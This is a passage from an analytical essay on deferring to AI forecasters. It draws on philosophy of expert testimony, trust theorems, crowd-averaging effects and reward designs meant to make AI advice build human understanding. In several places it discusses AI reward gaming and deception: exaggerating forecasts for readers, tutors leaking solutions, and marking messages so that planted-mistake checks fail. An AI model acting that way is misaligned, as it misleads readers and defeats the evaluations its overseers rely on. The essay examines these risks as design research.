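A developer therefore can't tell from the scoring rule alone whether a reader-trained AI would keep explaining itself. When a bare number and a good explanation lead to the same forecast, which one the model learns to give may depend on how it wrote before training and which messages it happened to try. The developer could train two copies of a model, one on readers told to ignore their own knowledge and one on readers who keep their own forecasts, and compare how often each copy exaggerates, gives sources or asks what the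 reader knows.

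## Is it a mistake to depend on a better forecaster?

An AI trained to make its readers' forecasts more accurate may end up with readers who copy it. If the AI is the better forecaster, it isn't obvious that they are wrong to do so. Philosophers have long argued about whether to defer to doctors, scientists and other experts, and most of their arguments also apply to an AI that gives probabilities.

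### The case for deferring

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that he could prove little of what he believes. For example, he believes that smoking causes lung cancer, although he has no evidence of his own. He argues that such a belief can still be rational if he has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for it. His reasons are then about the expert rather than about cancer. He may know, for example, that she has done the necessary research.

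Hardwig considers Kant's advice to think for oneself unrealistic, because anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts depend on one another too. He describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig thinks a layperson can raise objections but has to let the expert judge whether they are good, even if they still seem good to her. He allows her to refuse to defer when she suspects that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly.

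Zagzebski makes a stronger claim in *Epistemic Authority*. As *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) summarises it, someone who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all her earlier reasons on the matter. She still remembers those reasons but no longer bases her belief on them. In one of Zagzebski's examples, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry.

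If Ruth judges conscientiously that the AI is more likely than she is to be right about legislation, she should therefore say 70% on the housing bill, not stop at 55%. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) defines conscientiousness as using our faculties as well as we can to get the truth. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as basic authorities, so an AI forecaster would presumably qualify.

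Zagzebski's view draws on a track-record argument by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, which Lackey (2018) quotes at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose a person gives an authority's verdict extra weight but sometimes still overrules it. She makes mistakes as often as the authority when she follows it, but at her own higher rate when she overrules it, so she would do best never to overrule it. Zagzebski also cites an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always predict green and are right 75% of the time. People predict green on about three-quarters of the trials, so they are right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

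Raz assumes that the person has no other relevant information, so his argument applies much better to Ruth than to Nadia, who knows that the bill's sponsor has resigned.

### Trust and expected accuracy

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, prove an exact link between trusting a forecaster and expecting it to be accurate. For a yes-or-no event, a person trusts a forecaster if two things hold for every threshold t:

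- on the supposition that the forecaster's probability is at least t, her own probability is at least t;
- on the supposition that the forecaster's probability is at most t, her own is at most t.

"Total trust" extends this to estimates of any quantity, such as next week's rainfall. The theorem says that a person totally trusts a forecaster about a quantity if and only if she expects its estimate to be more accurate than her own under every strictly proper scoring rule. (The two tie only if she is certain that the forecaster's estimate equals hers.)

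The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible situations and that the forecaster has one precise set of probabilities in each. It also assumes that the person's own probabilities are fixed and known to her, and that the scoring rules meet a technical continuity condition. The forecaster need not be sure of its own reliability.

This example, adapted from one by Dorst and colleagues, shows what trust allows. A reader thinks these four cases are equally likely, so without advice her forecast is 50%.

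| Outcome | AI's forecast |
|---|---|
| Bill passes | 100% |
| Bill passes | 60% |
| Bill fails | 60% |
| Bill fails | 0% |

If she learns only that the AI's forecast is at least 60%, three cases remain and the bill passes in two of them, so her probability rises to 67%. If she learns instead only that it is at most 60%, her probability falls to 33%. The same pattern holds for the other thresholds, so she trusts the AI. She expects a Brier score of 0.25 from her own 50% forecast and 0.13 from copying the AI's.

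Yet the AI is slightly overconfident, because only half of the bills it rates at 60% pass. She would do a little better (0.125) by forecasting 50% whenever the AI forecasts 60%. Trust in this sense means she expects to do better by copying the AI than by ignoring it, but another use of its advice may be better still. *Local Trust* makes the same point with an advisor named Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75% but whose decisions are still worth following.

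The theorem requires better expected accuracy under every strictly proper rule, and Dorst and colleagues show that the Brier score alone is not enough. Suppose another AI forecasts a 90% chance of passing for half of all bills, of which 80% pass, and a 10% chance for the other half, of which 20% pass. A reader who would otherwise forecast 50% for every bill improves her expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.17 by copying the AI. But she does not totally trust it, because given that its forecast for a bill is at least 90%, her probability that the bill will pass is only 80%.

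This could cost her money. Suppose a ticket costs 85 cents and pays $1 if a bill passes. If the AI forecasts 90% when the true chance is 80%, she would buy the ticket and lose an average of 5 cents, whereas she would not buy it at her own forecast of 50%. A scoring rule that gave most of its weight to differences between 80% and 90% would also favour her own forecast. Someone whose decisions depend on extreme probabilities, such as an insurer, therefore needs to check both the AI's average score and how often its most confident forecasts come true.

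The theorem concerns what a person expects, so if she is wrong about how good the AI is, she can meet every condition and still copy a bad forecaster.

### What if the authority is wrong?

Lackey objects that people who replace their own reasons with an authority's cannot protect themselves when the authority says something absurd. Her example is a churchgoer who treats her pastor as an authority on morals and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything else she knows on the subject, she has no grounds for rejecting the claim.

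Zagzebski replies with the case of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient can trust her belief that the dose is too high more than her judgment that the doctor is a good guide to her health, and so stop treating him as an authority. Lackey answers that the instruction seems absurd only because of other things the patient knows, and Zagzebski's view rules out weighing the instruction against them.

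The objection seems right if Ruth lets the AI's forecasts completely replace her own judgment. If the AI confuses the housing bill with an older one and forecasts 95%, she needs her own view of the bill to notice that the number is odd. She also needs it to judge between two AIs that disagree.

Lackey's reply to Raz is less convincing as practical advice. She points out that people could do better than always obeying an authority if they followed it except when they knew, or were certain, that it was wrong. Exceptions based on knowledge can only help, because nobody can know something false. But people can be certain of false things, and the people in Berger and colleagues' data would on average have done better by copying the AI every time.

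A more workable policy is to follow a better forecaster by default and overrule it only for gross errors, such as when it describes the wrong bill. Hexsel similarly argues that a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. *Deference to AI* (2025) instead rejects preemption for AI and proposes a "total evidence" account, in which a person weighs an AI's answer as evidence alongside everything else they know.

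Lackey also prefers to treat experts as advisors, as jurors do when they weigh testimony from expert witnesses on both sides. She thinks such advisors are more likely to give people understanding, and that even people who can't tell which expert is right can tell which one explains things clearly and listens well. Those qualities are a poor test for chatbots, since Kim and colleagues' participants rated unsourced explanations of right and wrong answers about equally.

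### What understanding provides

Other philosophers think that people who defer to an expert can lack understanding even when the expert is right. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses why people find it odd to take someone's word on a moral question. One possible reason is that we should try to gain moral understanding and use it in our judgments. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills treats this understanding as a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. A person who accepts on trust that a certain lie was wrong might know it was wrong but be unable to say why or to judge a slightly different lie.

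Paul and Nadia have similar abilities with the housing bill. But part of Hills's case does not carry over to forecasting. Kant thought it matters morally that a person acts for the right reasons. If he was right, someone who does the right thing only because a friend told her to has missed something. A forecast of 70%, however, is just as good when it is based on the AI's good record. The abilities matter in forecasting mainly because they are useful.

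*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge, not understanding, but denies that relying on it is therefore bad. Ignoring a reliable source does not by itself produce understanding. If Ruth refused to look at the AI's number, she would understand the bill no better and her forecast would be worse. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* adds that testimony can give people understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly a matter of deference. If so, the same AI could improve both a person's forecasts and their understanding, depending on how they use it.

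### Trusting a record without following the argument

Hardwig thinks laypeople can spot only the more obvious frauds, and otherwise have to ask one expert about another. Forecasting is easier to check than medicine or physics, because anyone can compare a probability with what happened. So Ruth can have good reason to believe the AI is a better forecaster than she is without understanding any of its forecasts.

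Ruth needs a fairly long record to tell that the AI forecasts better than she does. Suppose her average Brier score is 0.16 and the AI's is 0.09. On a question like the housing bill, the AI's score is better than hers by 0.27 or worse by 0.33, depending on the outcome. If the difference typically varies by about 0.25 from question to question, she needs roughly 100 settled questions for an 80% chance of detecting the AI's advantage. Few people keep such a record themselves, but public tournaments can supply one. Ruth then also depends on whoever runs the tournament, in the kind of chain of dependence that Hardwig describes.

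A forecaster's track record supports trust only on questions like the ones it covers. Dorst and colleagues likewise say that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

### When everyone copies the same source

Even if every individual is right to defer, a group can lose something. People's errors partly cancel when someone averages their forecasts, but they cancel less if everyone makes the same mistakes. If n unbiased people each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then

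variance of the average's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average error is σ²/n, which shrinks toward zero as the group grows. If the correlation is 0.2, the variance never falls below σ²/5, so the average of a million forecasters is no better than the average of five independent ones.

Suppose 100 people forecast next year's inflation and are typically wrong by 2 percentage points. An AI is typically wrong by 1 point, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Everyone gives it the same weight. The table shows the typical error of one person and of the group's average, first when people's unaided errors are independent and then when they have a correlation of 0.5.

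| Weight on the AI | One person | Average of 100, independent at first | Average of 100, correlated at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each person's forecast becomes more accurate when they copy the AI. In the independent group, however, the average forecast becomes five times less accurate, because one piece of information replaces 100 separate ones. A researcher who scored only individuals would report a large improvement. In the correlated group, copying the AI also improves the average, because these people shared a mistake that averaging could not remove.

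In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked people to answer factual questions several times and showed some of them others' answers in between. Those who saw others' answers gave less diverse answers and grew more confident, but they did not become more accurate as a group.

Later studies have mixed results, as the table would suggest. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 to 9.8 on a scale of 100. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that some research finds benefits for both individuals and groups, while other research finds herding and shared bias. The results may vary partly because the effect depends on how the initial estimates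 are distributed, as the paper's title indicates.

People who resist influence may hold the information a group most needs. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* compares estimates from whole crowds with estimates based on the members who gave little weight to others' answers. When people estimated the length of the Swiss-Italian border, which is 734 kilometres, the crowd's estimate was 302 and one estimate based on the resisters was 714, although other ways of identifying resisters gave only 422 to 512. If everyone copied an AI from the start, nobody could identify such people. Collecting unaided forecasts first would preserve what they know.

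Paying people for their own accuracy will not necessarily protect the group's accuracy, because in the table each person does best by giving the AI a large weight. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports a similar conflict between individual rewards and group performance. There is little direct evidence about AI, though the badly prompted assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment did make the group's median forecast worse when they excluded the bitcoin question from the analysis.

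### Unfamiliar questions and bad faith

A good average can also hide failures on rare questions. Suppose 95 of every 100 questions are familiar, and on these the AI scores 0.09 and Ruth scores 0.16. On the other five, the AI scores 0.35, and Ruth would score 0.25 by answering 50% each time. Copying the AI on every question gives her an average of 0.103, far better than the 0.165 she would get alone. If she spotted the five unfamiliar questions and answered 50% on those instead, her average would improve only to 0.098. Her average score therefore gives her little incentive to learn to spot them, although they may include the questions that matter most, such as whether a government will survive an unprecedented crisis.

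She may also become less able to notice when the AI is failing. Lackey warns of "epistemic catastrophe" when someone who has relied on an authority comes to reject it. By then the person has passed up chances to gather evidence, hear opposing views and work out how the facts fit together. The studies of students and doctors who worked with AI suggest that skills can also weaken.

Ruth could still watch the AI's scores, but if she sees five questions settled each month, she will need 20 months to collect 100. A reader who knows the subject could notice a false claim about the housing bill the same day if she reads the explanation.

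A source that means to mislead can exploit this delay. If it averages 0.09 on 99 questions and then gives a deliberately false forecast that scores 0.90, its average rises only to about 0.098. Hardwig's exceptions for bias and bad faith help Ruth only if she suspects a motive, for example because the question concerns the AI company's own business. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey treats such experts as a problem for Zagzebski's view, while Hexsel argues that a narrower version of that view does not leave people defenseless against them.

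An AI can mislead without any such plan if it has learned to exaggerate for readers who move only halfway toward its forecast. If it gives 100% instead of 70%, a reader who starts at 40% and adopts its forecast can expect to do no better than if she had ignored it.

### Costs that remain when the AI is right

If an AI always gave the best probability anyone could reach with all the available information, nobody would lose accuracy by copying it. Averaging a crowd's forecasts could not improve on it, it would have no weaknesses on unfamiliar questions, and it would never mislead anyone. All of these problems therefore depend on the AI being wrong in some way, but even a good forecaster can cause them. In the inflation example, the AI was twice as accurate as any individual, and the independent group still lost accuracy by copying it.

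Other drawbacks would remain. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose colleague reviewed a patient's scans but had time to tell her only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda passes it on to the patient. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know that he has cancer, but argues that she is in no position to assert it to him as his doctor, because she can't answer his questions about it. An official who tells a minister that the housing bill has a 70% chance is in the same position if she has only the AI's number.

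She also can't tell the minister what would change the probability. If he wants the bill to pass, he needs to know whether to find a new sponsor or bring the vote forward, and he can't work that out from the 70% alone. She could ask the AI these questions too, but only while she has access to it, and the company that runs it can raise the price or withdraw it. The more her work depends on the AI, the harder it will be for her to refuse the company's terms.

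How much it matters to understand a forecast depends on what the forecast is for. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, and would gain very little from understanding the weather model. The official needs more than an accurate number because she has to explain her forecast, revise it when the news changes and advise on what to do about it.

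## Can a reward be made to pay for understanding?

If an AI's reward depends on the reader's accuracy on the question she asked about, the AI gets the same reward whether she copies its forecast or understands the reasons for it. To favour understanding, a developer has to score something that copying doesn't improve.

Suppose the housing bill has a 70% chance of passing and the reader starts at 40%. Some weeks later, she forecasts a transport bill without the AI. This bill is at an earlier stage, where only 30% of bills pass, and she would say 40% again if she had learned nothing from the AI. When she asks about the housing bill, the AI can give her its 70% forecast, the base rates for both stages, or both the forecast and the base rates. The table shows one plausible set of responses. It assumes that she won't use the base rates later if she also gets the forecast, since Gajos and Mamykina's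 participants learned little from explanations that came with an answer.

| AI's message | Forecast for the housing bill | Expected Brier score | Later forecast for the transport bill | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.3000 | 40% | 0.2200 |
| Forecast only | 55% | 0.2325 | 40% | 0.2200 |
| Base rates only | 55% | 0.2325 | 35% | 0.2125 |
| Both | 60% | 0.2200 | 40% | 0.2200 |

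The usual reward favours sending both, but only the base rates on their own help her with the transport bill.

### Questions the AI could not foresee

The developer could instead reward the AI for the reader's forecast on the transport bill. If the AI could predict that question, it could add "and 30% for the transport bill" to its message. So the developer has to draw the question at random after the AI has written its message. If the question could be about any bill at any stage, a general fact is more useful than a list of answers.

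The closest tested precedent is *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), which valued explanations by how much they helped a student model after the explanations were removed. The teacher was a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive, and each explanation highlighted a tenth of the words in a review. Student models were trained on the teacher's verdicts, with or without the highlights, and then predicted its verdicts on new reviews without highlights.

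Removing the highlights during the test prevents an explanation from scoring well just by giving away the teacher's verdict. For example, an explanation could always highlight the first words of a positive review and the next few words of a negative one. A student that saw these highlights during the test would get every answer right. When the highlights were removed for the test, one student model trained with them on 1,000 reviews matched the teacher 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without explanations and 93.9% for one trained with the most useful kind.

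The method has not been shown to work with people. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 online workers 40 reviews with highlights, then tested them on 20 without. Workers who had seen the type of highlights that helped the models most were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for those who had seen random highlights. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. The students also had to predict the teacher's verdict rather than the truth, so learning the teacher's mistakes would have raised their scores. Scoring forecasts against outcomes avoids that problem.

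Pruthi and colleagues only compared existing kinds of explanation. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) went further and optimised the explanations themselves, so that student models learned more from them. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, applied a similar idea to tutors that hold a conversation. Their tutor discussed a mathematics problem with a student model, which then tried a variant with different numbers or a different story. The researchers hid everything the tutor had said, so the student could see only its own side of the conversation. The reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

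gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A student that went from 40% to 55% would have a gain of 0.25.

Even this test did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions. With no penalty for doing so, their smallest tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, and its students gained 0.23. When the researchers penalised handing over solutions and making false statements, the figures were 31% and 0.25. The student did about equally well whether it worked out the answer or copied it, so the reward for learning gave the tutor little reason to stop. (Each version had only one training run.)

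A forecaster could likewise do well by memorising that 70% of bills pass at one stage and 30% at another, without knowing why. Knowing these rates is still more useful than having a single forecast. To reward deeper understanding, the developer would have to include questions for which the base rates are wrong, such as one about a bill whose sponsor has just resigned. Someone has to write these questions, and readers have to spend time answering them. An AI rewarded only for the transport bill would also leave the reader with a less accurate forecast on the housing bill, at 55% when she could have reached 60%.

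### Waiting before the test

If the test comes weeks later, the AI earns a reward only for what the reader remembers. This favours short, memorable facts and practice in using them.

A developer who also cares about today's forecast can combine the two. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the reward

(1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × later accuracy without AI.

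The learners chose exercise plans for fictional clients. For each client, the system decided whether to offer no help, an explanation, an explanation with a recommendation, or help on request. The later test was part of the same series of questions, so it measured learning over a period much shorter than weeks.

In the example, sending the forecast along with the base rates improves today's score by 0.0125 but worsens the later score by 0.0075, compared with sending the base rates alone. Base rates alone therefore earn the higher reward only if λ is above 0.0125/0.02, or 0.625. If five such bills come up later and all count, the threshold falls to 0.25. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model where an algorithm chooses which information a person considers. The more weight the algorithm gives to future decisions,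 the more often it chooses informative facts that the person hasn't yet learned to use.

The AI could also raise later scores by teaching readers to give the same answer every time. Suppose half of the later bills have a 70% chance and half have a 30% chance. A reader who always says 40% expects an average score of 0.26. One who always says 50% does better, with an expected score of 0.25, even if she knows nothing about stages. A reader who learned the base rates and moved halfway from 40% toward them would expect 0.2225. The developer can allow for this by rewarding only scores better than the best single answer would get.

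Someone also has to supervise the test, because the reader might consult another AI. And if weaker readers stop taking part, the average score rises even though nobody has learned more.

A delayed test can encourage practice only if the training covers a long enough period. Macina and colleagues trained their tutors on one problem at a time, and the largest tutor stopped asking students to work independently. It asked them to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, which could be rewarded within the conversation.

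### Who were the learners?

Recent projects mostly use models as learners, because people are slow and expensive to test. This makes it hard to know whether the rewards in these projects would produce understanding in people.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, trained a tutor on student models with different preferences, such as for a plan or a comparison. The student models solved 36% of problems alone, 48.6% with the untrained tutor and 69.0% with the trained one. But each was tested on the problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still in view, so the reward measured assisted performance. People only judged the teaching, and they preferred the trained tutor in 79.6% of comparisons.

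Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, tried to make the simulated learners more realistic by training them on real students' records. In chess, their simulated students chose the move the real player made about 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 acting as the student. Experts also gave better ratings to a chess tutor trained with one of these simulators. But the researchers count a simulator as better when it adopts the answer the tutor is steering it toward, which in their data is always the correct one. A simulated forecaster chosen this way might follow bad advice just as readily, so it would be a poor test of discernment.

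Two projects did measure learning in people. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a drone-racing coach in a simulator. In a study with 33 people, learners improved more with this coach than with other AI coaches. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung, Zhang and colleagues gave high-school students in Taipei a five-month programming course. All the students had the same chatbot, but an algorithm chose the difficulty of practice problems for half of them. Among the 770 students in the analysis, that half scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI.

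The Taipei result shows that a system can adapt to people and improve what they later do alone. But the algorithm chose among four levels of difficulty, which is much simpler than learning what to write. A new trial would also need about 700 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, unless it adjusted for differences between students.

### How many forecasts would it take?

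In forecasting, unlike in mathematics and programming, a good answer can score badly by chance. A forecast of 35% on the transport bill scores 0.1225 if the bill fails and 0.4225 if it passes. The difference of 0.30 is 40 times the 0.0075 that the reader gains by knowing the base rates.

To estimate how many settled questions a test would need, suppose that two similar people forecast each question without AI, and that an AI has taught only one of them. Let δ be the average improvement in the Brier score, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between their scores across questions. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is about

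n = 7.84 × σ²/δ².

If the two forecasts typically differ by 16 percentage points and the events are about as uncertain as the housing bill, σ is about 0.15. The table also shows a less favourable assumption.

| Improvement in unaided Brier score | Questions if σ = 0.15 | Questions if σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 (10% of a score of 0.16) | 690 | 1,900 |
| 0.012 | 1,200 | 3,400 |
| 0.0075 (the transport bill) | 3,100 | 8,700 |

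The first row is roughly the effect of the Good Judgment Project's training. The second is the effect that an analysis on Metaculus estimated for doubling the number of forecasters in an average. If five questions resolve each month, a test with 690 questions would take more than 11 years.

These figures are for independent questions. If the questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the test would need almost twice as many. Even with independent questions, in a simulation on Metaculus, 100 questions revealed a fairly large difference between two forecasters less than half the time.

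Having many people answer the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed, because individual differences average out. If the average forecasts of two large groups differed by 5 points, σ would fall to about 0.05, and the first row would need only about 65 to 80 questions. This is why Chang and colleagues could detect the effect of training with around a hundred people per group. A developer could also avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events that readers don't remember.

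### Leaving out the number

A simpler change is to keep scoring today's forecast but forbid the AI from stating its own. In the example, this leaves the base rates as the only useful message. The reader reaches 55% instead of 60% on the housing bill, and carries the base rates over to the transport bill.

The rule gives the AI a reason to supply better arguments, but the AI can still exaggerate a base rate, just as it could exaggerate a forecast. It might claim that every past bill at this stage passed, and the reader could then apply that false figure to later bills. So someone has to check the facts, which one of Macina and colleagues' two penalties was meant to ensure.

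The AI can also hint at its forecast. Macina and colleagues used another model to detect when a tutor had given away a solution, but their trained tutors still gave solutions away in 9% to 32% of conversations. Preventing this is harder with forecasts than with solutions to mathematics problems, because an AI can come close to stating its forecast by saying "very likely to pass" or "70% of such bills pass".

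*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) rewards a teacher model according to the probability a student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the teacher's explanation. The teacher could use a related trick and score well just by repeating the solution, so the reward also favours explanations whose steps are plausible to the student given the question and the earlier steps. This would discourage an unexplained "70%", but perhaps not a plausible falsehood.

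A developer could reduce the reward if readers could guess the AI's forecast too accurately from its reasons. But this would also penalise good arguments, since a sound case for 70% should bring a careful reader close to 70%.

### Advice with planted mistakes

To reward discernment, the developer can plant mistakes in some of the advice and reward the AI when readers reject them. Suppose this time the reader has the AI's help with the transport bill, but a separate program has changed the advice to describe the wrong stage and forecast 70%. If she moves halfway from 40% to the AI's forecast, she says 55%, with an expected score of 0.2725. If she has learned the base rates, she may notice the mistake and stay at 35%, with an expected score of 0.2125. The difference of 0.06 is eight times the improvement her knowledge made when she forecast alone, so detecting it would take far fewer questions.

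The mistake has to move the forecast away from the truth. If the program changed the housing forecast from 70% to 95%, a reader who started at 40% and moved halfway would say 67.5%, and the reward would be higher because she was fooled. The developer could instead measure how far the mistake moved her, which also avoids waiting for the outcome.

This reward favours advice that readers can check, such as base rates with links to the records. An AI could also earn it by making readers distrust everything. With the numbers in this example, that would raise its reward only if more than 56% of the advice contained planted mistakes, because readers would lose the benefit of the sound advice. A harder problem is that the AI might put a recognisable phrase in all its messages. If the program's changes removed that phrase, readers could spot the mistakes without thinking about them. If the AI wrote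 the mistakes itself, it would get the most reward by making them obvious.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proposes planting mistakes in an AI's answers to keep the people who check them motivated. In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses an effort e from 0 to 1, which costs her e²/2 and gives her a probability e of catching a mistake. If she earns R for each correct answer and the AI is wrong with probability p, she does best by choosing e = pR. To get an effort of 0.5, her employer must pay 2.5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. If the employer instead plants mistakes in 5% of the answers and pays a bonus of 10 for each one she corrects, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however accurate the AI is.

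Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's real past mistakes, which look natural, but there may be too few of them. They also assume that workers know how often the employer plants mistakes, though not where. Forecasters should know at least that much and agree beforehand to receive planted mistakes, because people who ask for advice normally expect it to be sincere. They should not have to use the altered advice for real decisions, and they should get a correction as soon as they answer, because they might rely on a false base rate for months if the correction came only with the outcome.

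Telling people about the mistakes probably makes them more careful than usual, so the test may overstate their discernment. In the exercise study, the AI recommended the worse plan on 25% of questions in one stage and 28.6% in another. Such a high error rate is easier to justify in a study with fictional clients than in an assistant people use at work.

### When only the decision matters

An organisation that only needs an accurate forecast may have no reason to pay for any of these rewards. If the AI's 70% forecast for the housing bill is right, using it directly gives an expected score of 0.21, which is better than the score for any message in the first table.

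*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) supports this view with an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* adds that as AI errors become rarer, managers may rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, because paying people to stay alert becomes too expensive.

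Using a formula to combine the AI's forecast with an independent human one can be better still, but teaching the person may add little to the result. Suppose, as before, that the person scores 0.16, the AI scores 0.09, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best fixed mixture then scores 0.083. If training improves the person's score by 10%, to 0.144, the mixture improves only to 0.081. If she has also learned the AI's way of reasoning and the correlation rises to 0.6, the mixture scores 0.085, which is worse than with no training. The organisation may gain more if she learns things the AI doesn't know.

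This argument is strongest for routine forecasts that nobody has to explain or revise, such as how many applications a grant programme will receive. It is weaker for the official who has to tell a minister what would change the housing bill's chances. She could still use the AI's number, or the mixture, for today's decision and learn from practice questions about past bills. The outcomes of those bills are already known, and a mistake planted in a practice question can't affect policy.
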